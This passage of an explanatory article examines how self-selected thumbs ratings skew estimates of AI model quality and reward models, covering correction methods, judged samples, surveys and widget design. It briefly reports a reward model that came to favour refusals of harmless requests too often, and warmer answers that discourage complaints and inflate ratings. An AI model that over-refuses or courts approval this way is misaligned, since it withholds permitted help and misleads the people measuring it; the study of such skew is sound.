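For a real product, they suggest setting the assumptions from the dashboard. If 5% of answers get a thumbs-up and 10% get a thumbs-down, the company doubles the thumbs-up share to get *r*_up = 10% and divides 10 by 5 to get κ = 2. They write that this requires no estimate of quality. But both steps are correct only if half the answers are good, and putting the resulting κ back into the correction formula returns 50% whatever the original counts were.

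The researchers reply that their priors are wide enough to cover the error for any true quality between 30% and 70%, a range they call wider than is reasonable for a commercial product. But the deployed system they cite as motivation had an estimated quality of 83%. In the Claude ratings studied by Sharma and colleagues, 75.7% were positive in October 2024 and 73.4% the next month. The dashboard method would give Claude a κ of about one third, meaning that satisfied users were three times as likely to click as dissatisfied ones. That is possible, but so is a κ of 2.5 with a quality of about 88%. A company would do better to take κ from outside evidence. Morandi and Viswanathan mention surveys of other digital products in which the ratio of negative to positive feedback was between 1.5 and 6, but that ratio depends on product quality as well as on who clicked.

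Even a correct assumption can go out of date. Morandi and Viswanathan expect their values to carry over to new versions of a model as long as the feedback widget stays the same. Suppose a company correctly finds that κ is 3, then adds a follow-up form that halves the number of thumbs-down from 12 to 6. If it keeps using 3, its approval estimate rises from 80% to 89%, though the assistant hasn't changed. A warmer model that discouraged complaints could cause the same error with no change to the widget.

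The simulated conditions were also more favorable than those of a real product would be. The simulated users never clicked thumbs-up out of politeness, and they rated far more answers than real users do. Nearly half of the answers were excluded because they fitted no topic, and in a real product the assistant might handle such unusual requests worst.

The method also estimates quality only for the whole system and for each topic, so it doesn't provide a reward for each answer. Its errors were largest in topics with fewer than 30 ratings. The clustering program sorted prompts, not answers, so a plain answer and a warm answer to the same question always belong to the same topic. The correction can improve a dashboard, but it can't supply a reward model with information about which of the two answers is rated too highly.

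### Correcting the reward model itself

Several methods published in 2026 apply similar corrections during reward model training. *CausalRM* weights each training example by the estimated chance that a user would give feedback on that response, and also corrects for mistaken ratings. It reports gains of 49.2% and 32.7% on two safety tests.

Weights of this kind can correct for some answers attracting more feedback than others, but they can't remove the skew between the plain and warm answers from the previous section, each of which satisfied 800 of 1,000 users. The plain answer received 28 ratings and the warm one 22, so each rating would have a weight of about 36 for the plain answer and 45 for the warm one. Because a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down on the same answer get the same weight, observed approval stays at 57% for the plain answer and 73% for the warm one.

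Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, studied products that record only positive actions, such as copying an answer. A user who doesn't copy an answer may have disliked it, or may have liked it but had no reason to copy it. The paper's method, ImplicitRM, trains one model to estimate whether the user liked the answer and another to estimate whether the user was inclined to act. It uses both estimates to divide the uncopied answers into probable likes and probable dislikes, then retrains both models on the result.

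The researchers simulated copying on three public datasets with known quality scores. The table shows R², which measures how well a reward model predicted those scores (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average).

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every uncopied answer as disliked | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| The same, with inverse-probability weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
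| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Plain weighting made predictions worse on one dataset and barely changed them on another. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak results of such methods to uncopied answers wrongly counted as dislikes, an error that weighting does not correct.

ImplicitRM's advantage is large, but its proof of unbiasedness assumes that it correctly estimates the chance that a user liked each answer they didn't copy. Copy counts alone can't confirm those estimates. An answer that 90% of users like and 10% of those users copy gets as many copies as an answer that 10% like and 90% of those users copy. The method therefore relies on regularities in the text and in its starting model to tell the two cases apart. These may be adequate for simulated copying, but nobody has shown that they are for real users.

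Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, accept that some outside information is necessary. They deal with false ratings rather than missing ones, such as a polite thumbs-up for a bad answer. If μ is the chance that a satisfied user gives a negative rating and ν the chance that a dissatisfied user gives a positive one, the earlier formula for accidental clicks becomes:

P(thumbs-up) = (1 − μ − ν) · P(satisfied) + ν

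Suppose μ is 10%, ν is 20% and 76% of ratings are positive. Subtracting 20 points and dividing by 0.7 gives a true satisfaction rate of 80%. The researchers note that noisy feedback alone generally isn't enough to determine μ and ν, which may differ for every answer. They therefore set aside 5% of the training data, gave it correct labels, and trained a model to estimate the two error rates so that the corrected ratings would resemble the correct labels on similar answers.

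In tests with simulated errors, the method raised R² on HelpSteer from −0.187 to 0.343. A version that assumed a single error rate for every answer reached only 0.100, so much of the gain came from letting the rates vary. The method doesn't address users who never click, but it shows how a small trusted sample can help train a reward model on a much larger flawed one.

### A few hundred judged answers

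To break the deadlock over *q* and κ, a company can choose answers at random, whether or not anybody rated them, and find out how many were good. The sample can be surprisingly small. For a 95% margin of error *m*, it needs about this many answers:

*n* = 1.96² · *q*(1 − *q*) / *m*²

| Margin of error | If *q* is about 80% | If *q* is about 50% (the worst case) |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 62 | 97 |
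| ±5 points | 246 | 385 |
| ±3 points | 683 | 1,068 |
| ±1 point | 6,147 | 9,604 |

These numbers are the same whether the assistant writes a hundred thousand answers or a billion. By the same formula, about 30 randomly chosen answers with reliable judgements would give an interval as narrow as the one Morandi and Viswanathan obtained from roughly 1,700 simulated ratings.

Survey researchers make this comparison using the effective sample size, which *Missing data as data* defines as the size of a random sample that would be as accurate as the self-selected one. When true approval is 80% and the dashboard shows 57%, the effective sample size is about three ratings, even if the company has millions. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found a similar loss in a survey of vaccination in India, which typically had 25,000 respondents a week but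 produced estimates about as accurate as those from a random sample of two people.

A company can correct its volunteered ratings by having judges assess a random sample of answers. Dividing the odds of satisfaction in the sample by the odds on the dashboard gives the correction factor, κ. Suppose 100,000 answers received 1,600 thumbs-up and 1,200 thumbs-down, and judges found that 320 of 400 random answers were good. Estimated true approval is then 80%, give or take 4 points, which puts κ between about 2.4 and 3.9. The company can multiply the odds in its daily ratings by κ until it changes the widget or the model, and then judge a new sample.

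An AI judge can make the sample more informative. Suppose it marks 88% of all 100,000 answers as good, but on the 400 random answers its share of good verdicts is 8 points higher than people's. Subtracting the 8 points gives an estimate of 80%. If the AI and the people disagree on one answer in ten, the margin of error falls from 4 points to 3, as if people had judged almost 700 answers. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) warn in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that the method gives biased results when labels are missing not at random. Checking the AI judge against thumbs ratings instead of random answers would therefore bring back the original skew.

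Random samples are less efficient for studying rare failures because they contain few of them. In an example from *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), an AI labeller missed 55% of the postings it should have flagged, but a random sample of 250 postings contained only about 18 of those misses. If 5% of an assistant's answers fail severely, a random sample of 400 will contain about 20 of those failures. A company can instead judge more answers from difficult topics, for example 200 of the 9,000 emails and 200 of the 1,000 pieces of code. Each judged email then has a weight of 45 and each judged piece of code a weight of 5. Inverse-probability weighting is reliable here because the company chose the sampling probabilities itself.

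Correcting a reward model requires more judgements, because κ may differ between kinds of answers. A company would need judgements of about 200 warm answers and 200 plain ones to have an 80% chance of detecting that the ratings unfairly favour the warm ones by the margin in the example. Testing 50 kinds would take about 10,000 judgements, and someone would first have to suspect that those kinds attract different raters.

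The sample's labels also reflect the views of whoever judges it. If the judges disagree with users as often as BlenderBot 3's crowdworkers did, the estimate of κ mixes users' clicking habits with differences of opinion between users and judges. To learn what its users think, the company has to ask randomly chosen users and get most of them to answer.

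## Changing what the interface asks

A company can also try to reduce the skew at its source by changing the widget. The easiest part to change is the follow-up form, which a product can open after every rating, after none, or after a random sample of them.

### Moving the follow-up form

In a 2021 blog post, YouTube described surveys in which viewers rate a video from one to five stars. It asks those who give one or two stars why they rated the video so low, and those who give four or five why they liked it. The post mentions no such question after three stars, so a viewer in a hurry may have a reason to choose that rating.

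Showing a form after both ratings collects explanations for praise, which a form shown only after a thumbs-down misses. But the form may deter satisfied and dissatisfied users to different degrees. If users still submit a share *s*_up of the thumbs-up and a share *s*_down of the thumbs-down, the form multiplies κ by *s*_down / *s*_up. The table applies this to the earlier example of 1,000 answers, of which 800 satisfied the user.

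| Form | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | κ | Apparent approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 12 | 3 | 57% |
| After thumbs-down, deters half | 16 | 6 | 1.5 | 73% |
| After both, deters half of each | 8 | 6 | 3 | 57% |
| After both, deters three quarters of thumbs-up and half of thumbs-down | 4 | 6 | 6 | 40% |

The last row is plausible because satisfied users have no problem to report and gain little by explaining. In that case, a form that looks fair could skew the ratings more than no form would, and the company would also lose 18 of its 28 ratings.

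Removing the form restores the first row, including whatever difference already existed between satisfied and dissatisfied users. It also removes the explanations.

A company can keep some explanations by saving every click immediately and opening the form after a random tenth of all ratings, positive and negative. In the example, 100,000 answers would produce 2,800 ratings and about 280 forms. If half of those users finished the form, the company would have about 140 explanations. Most ratings would take one click, so the form should discourage fewer people, though nobody seems to have measured how many. The people who finish the form may still differ from those who close it.

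Designers can also delay the questions, as in surveys that group follow-up questions at the end. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes POPROX, a research platform that sends people personalised news. Its users get a short weekly survey on a five-week cycle, sometimes about one newsletter and sometimes about the whole week. The survey also collects opinions from "passive" users, which click records would miss.

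An assistant could show a user one of last week's answers and ask for feedback on it. By then, someone who asked for a museum's opening hours may have visited and found out whether the answer was right. However, people forget why they asked and what they did with the answer, and those who have stopped using the assistant are unlikely to reply.

### Asking people chosen at random

The changes so far mostly affect people who would have clicked anyway. A survey shown to randomly chosen users about randomly chosen answers can also reach people who wouldn't have. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Five of those platforms already used surveys about individual posts or videos. They point out that a small fraction of users often accounts for most clicks, while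 a survey can sample everybody.

Most people ignore surveys. At the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, questionnaires appear on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of those questionnaires get a click, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). That is less than one response per 10,000 views. At those rates, an assistant would have to give at least four million answers to collect 400 responses.

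The low response rate also brings back the original problem. Suppose 80% of the people who respond are satisfied. If 60% of those asked respond, true approval must lie between 48% and 88%, depending on what the others think. If only 2% respond, it could be anywhere from 1.6% to 99.6%. A company would therefore learn more by persuading 500 people to answer than by asking 50,000 and hearing back from only a few of them.

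Kuaishou tries to make answering easy by putting one question at the bottom of the video, which viewers can answer with a single click while the video keeps playing. But the question appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. Li and colleagues reasonably want responses from people who have seen enough to judge, but the rule leaves out people who disliked the video immediately. An assistant that surveyed only users who continued the conversation would similarly miss those who had given up.

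*Retentive Relevance*, a study of personalised video recommendations by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, avoided this by triggering surveys at random, regardless of whether people had watched a video, reacted to it or skipped it. The surveys showed the video's thumbnail above the question as a reminder. To correct for nonresponse, the researchers weighted the replies by characteristics such as age group, region and activity on the platform. *USM* (2024) uses a separate model to predict which users will submit a survey. Neither correction is sure to remove the bias that arises when satisfaction itself affects who responds.

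Even imperfect surveys can improve on guesses from behaviour. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asked people in randomly chosen sessions how well a video matched their interests. When Meta's older rules predicted a match, people's answers agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on survey responses raised that to 63.2%. In a test with more than 10 million users, recommendations that used the model increased high survey ratings by 5.4% and reduced low ones by 6.84%. Some improvement in ratings was likely because Meta had trained the model to predict them, but total engagement also rose by 5.2%.

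These platforms use a small number of survey responses to predict what everyone else would say. YouTube tests its predictions on responses it held back from training, but those responses also come from people who answer surveys, so the test can't show whether the predictions are right for people who don't. One platform at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual responses, which means the predictions explained about 4% of the variation. Random surveys therefore seem better suited to measuring an assistant's average performance than to scoring each of its answers.

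The wording of the question matters too. Bakhshi and colleagues asked separate samples of about 59,000 to 76,000 people whether a video matched their interests, whether it was worth their time, or whether they were likely to return for more like it. Responses to the last question correlated only moderately with the other two (0.58 with interests and 0.63 with time). Ratings of an assistant's answer could likewise differ depending on whether users are asked if it was correct, if it was pleasant, or if it solved the problem.

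### More grades, or two answers at once

A thumbs widget gives a clumsy sentence and an invented legal case the same label. More grades could separate them, but might discourage people from rating. Netflix has both reduced and increased the number of grades it offers. *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down* (Samuelson, 2017) reports that the company replaced five stars with two thumbs in 2017, after tests on hundreds of thousands of users in 2016. Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* reports that ratings rose by 200%, to three times as many. Gibson Biddle, a former Netflix product manager, recalled only twice as many, according to *Why Netflix Removed Its 5-Star Ratings* from What's on Netflix.

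Netflix's thumbs differed from its stars in more than the number of grades. Netflix explained that many members had misunderstood the stars because they looked like the average scores on shopping sites. A thumbs-down also benefited the member by removing the title from the homepage. Most assistants offer no comparable reward for rating an answer.

Netflix also did not publish how the mix of ratings changed, so the larger dataset may have had the same skew as before. The company had another reason to distrust star ratings, because its vice-president of product saw a big gap between what people rated highly and what they watched, according to Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017).

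Five years later Netflix added a third grade, a double thumbs-up for favourites. *Double the Thumbs For Even Better Recommendations* explains that people's feelings can go beyond like or dislike. The extra grade separates strong praise from mild praise but offers no grade for mild complaints, which an assistant's developer is probably most likely to miss. Kuaishou's survey has a middle option, "Uncertain", intended to reduce the noise from forced choices. An assistant could offer "partly right", but its developer would then have to decide how to count that answer.

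Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, estimated how much information extra grades contain. They asked 39 crowdworkers 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, then merged the grades into five-point and two-point versions. They used the answers of a few people in one half of the group to predict the opinions of the other half. With two grades, a trained model needed almost as many people as simple averaging did. With five grades it needed about 44% fewer, and with eleven about 54% fewer.

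Averaging doesn't use the extra detail. The estimated share of people who would score something 2 or lower is just the share who did so in the sample, regardless of whether the others gave a 3 or a 10. But the researchers merged the grades afterwards, so their experiment can't show whether people respond less often when they face a longer scale.

Side-by-side comparisons avoid scales and also reduce selection bias. If people who prefer answer A respond at rate *r*_A and people who prefer B at rate *r*_B, the observed odds in favour of A are the true odds multiplied by *r*_A / *r*_B. Choosing either answer takes one click, so this ratio should often be close to 1. It may differ from 1 when one answer is much longer, since people who like long answers may also be more willing to read both.

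Comparisons can also distinguish between answers that would both get a thumbs-up. When Bansal and colleagues had people rate answers one at a time, about 80% scored above the midpoint, and many got full marks. But the company has to generate a second answer, and the user has to read it. A comparison also produces a winner even when both answers are bad, and it doesn't correct for people's preference for answers that agree with them.

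### The layout of the question

Small changes in layout can affect labels even when nobody opts out. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) paid 917 people to mark which of 3,000 tweets contained offensive language or hate speech. They randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts, all covering the same tweets.

| Layout | Marked offensive | Marked as hate speech |
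|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common layout in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks.

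The researchers then trained copies of BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each layout and tested them on unseen tweets. For offensive language, the model trained on single-screen labels had a balanced accuracy of 77.2%, while the other models scored between 79.2% and 80.2%. For hate speech, the models ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%, and the single-screen model was not clearly worse. The layout therefore changed the labels more than it changed the models' accuracy. The accuracy figures are hard to interpret, though, because the researchers had no layout they could treat as correct and used labels from all five as the test.

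AI judges are also sensitive to layout. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on labelling the same tweets under 12 task designs. A model usually repeated its labels when the design stayed the same, but changed more of them when the design changed. The share of tweets marked as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across models and designs. The models' totals varied across designs with a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points, compared with about 3 for people. A company that uses an AI judge to check its thumbs ratings should therefore try several prompts and compare the labels from each with human judgements.

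### Reading the conversation instead

Some developers infer satisfaction from the user's next message instead of asking for a rating. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 such messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 82% expressed no verdict on the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Typed feedback is therefore more common than clicked ratings, but it is mostly negative.

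To find more approval, the researchers counted relevant follow-up questions as positive, although confused users might ask them too. They also relabelled some neutral messages as positive if the user had reacted well to something similar within two turns. They dropped the remaining neutral messages, which left about 186,000 examples for training reward models.

The larger of their two models scored 69.7% on the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore superficial style. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%, so ordinary conversations still contain useful information. On another test, RewardBench, their larger model scored 86.0%, compared with 95.1% for the best conventional model. Training on messages from ten times as many users, with the total number of examples held constant, also improved the results.

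A few bad labels could do a lot of damage, however. Users often complained when the assistant rightly refused a request, and the researchers corrected 572 such cases, about 0.3% of the data. The corrections raised the share of test cases in which the smaller reward model preferred a proper refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%, but lowered its accuracy on harmless requests, where the assistant should help, from 97.0% to 72.0%. The average of the two scores improved, but the model now favored refusals too often.

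The measured amount of feedback in a conversation also depends on who counts it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* counts a rephrased request as negative feedback. The researchers read 34 WildChat conversations and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages (88%), far above the 18% that Peng and colleagues' classifier found in the same collection. In the conversations the researchers had fully annotated, GPT-4o-mini detected only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

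Training a model on that feedback helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. One reason may be that many complaints add a wish that the original request didn't contain, so acting on them doesn't make a better answer for someone else making the same request. In one comparison, a stronger model rewrote some answers using the user's complaint and others from the original request alone. When a reward model judged them without seeing the complaint, the version that used it won only 19% of the time.

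Being stricter about what counts as approval creates a different problem. Kongsilp's earlier systems had mistaken polite thanks for success, so he built one that first checks whether a message contains a clear verdict. It misread 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, down from 15.8%. For two weeks, four of the five shopping assistants that learned from it performed nearly as well as those that learned from the true outcome. By day 60 they had lost most of that gain, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures.

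Those assistants learned from only about two successes a day, while assistants with access to the true outcome learned from about 20. Kongsilp doesn't know whether this scarcity caused the decline, but a developer who waits for unmistakable praise from real users could face the same shortage.

Reading conversations also can't show how the user reacted to the last answer, and no classifier can fix this. The last answer has no reply, whether it solved the problem or made the user give up.

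### An experiment on the form itself

A company with a widely used assistant could measure the effect of the follow-up form directly by randomly assigning new users to one of three groups: no form, a form after a thumbs-down, or the same form after either thumb. Each person has to stay in one group, because people may learn to expect the form. Existing users may have already learned to expect it, so new users are better. All three groups would use the same assistant, and the company would record every first click and every submitted form.

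The main comparison should start after each user's first rating of either kind. Users give that rating before any form appears, so those who give one should be similar in all three groups. The company would then follow their ratings for about eight weeks.

The main outcome is the difference in thumbs-down clicks between the first two groups. If thumbs-up clicks rose in the second group, some users might be giving false praise to avoid the form. The third group would show whether asking everyone restores the balance or mainly drives away satisfied users.

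The number of answers needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, is about:

*n* = 7.85 · ( *p*₁(1−*p*₁) + *p*₂(1−*p*₂) ) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the share of answers that get a thumbs-down without the form, and *p*₂ is the share with it. In the running example, *p*₁ is 1.2%. If the form cuts complaints by 15%, which is towards the upper end of the losses in the survey experiments, *p*₂ is 1.02% and *n* is about 53,000.

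Answers to the same person are correlated because some people complain more than others. With *m* answers per person and a correlation of ρ, the company must multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. The table assumes 20 answers per person after the first rating and a ρ of 0.05, which a company could check in its existing logs.

| Fall in complaints | People per group if 1.2% of answers get a thumbs-down | People per group if 0.3% do |
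|---|---|---|
| 50% | 380 | 1,530 |
| 15% | 5,200 | 20,900 |
| 7% | 24,800 | 100,200 |

These are people who have rated at least once. If one new user in four ever rates, the company must enrol four times as many. Comparing every pair of groups would add about a third to the required sample, because running three tests calls for a stricter threshold.

The company would also need judgements that don't depend on clicks. Since the assistant is the same for everyone, the company could have judges rate 400 random answers from each group and pool the results to estimate true approval to within about 2 points. It could then calculate κ for each group. The judges should not know which group an answer came from or how the user rated it. They should also grade 400 thumbs-down answers per group as mild or severe failures, enough to detect a shift of about 10 points in the share that are severe. Asking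 a random sample of users would show where their standards differ from the judges'.

Finally, the company would train a reward model on each group's ratings, first with equal numbers of ratings to isolate the effect of skew, and then with all of them to include the effect of losing data. Kern and colleagues trained each of their models ten times from different random starting points, which would help here too. The company should test the reward models on pairs of answers to the same prompt that independent judges have compared. If two models disagree on a tenth of the pairs, about 2,000 pairs would be enough to detect a 2-percentage-point difference in accuracy.

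This last stage is by far the most expensive. At the example's rate of 28 ratings per 1,000 answers, collecting 100,000 ratings takes about 3.6 million answers per group. The company could include pairs of warm and plain answers that judges consider equally good. If the reward model from the group with a form after thumbs-down scores the warm answers higher, and no other group's model does, the form has changed what the assistant would learn.
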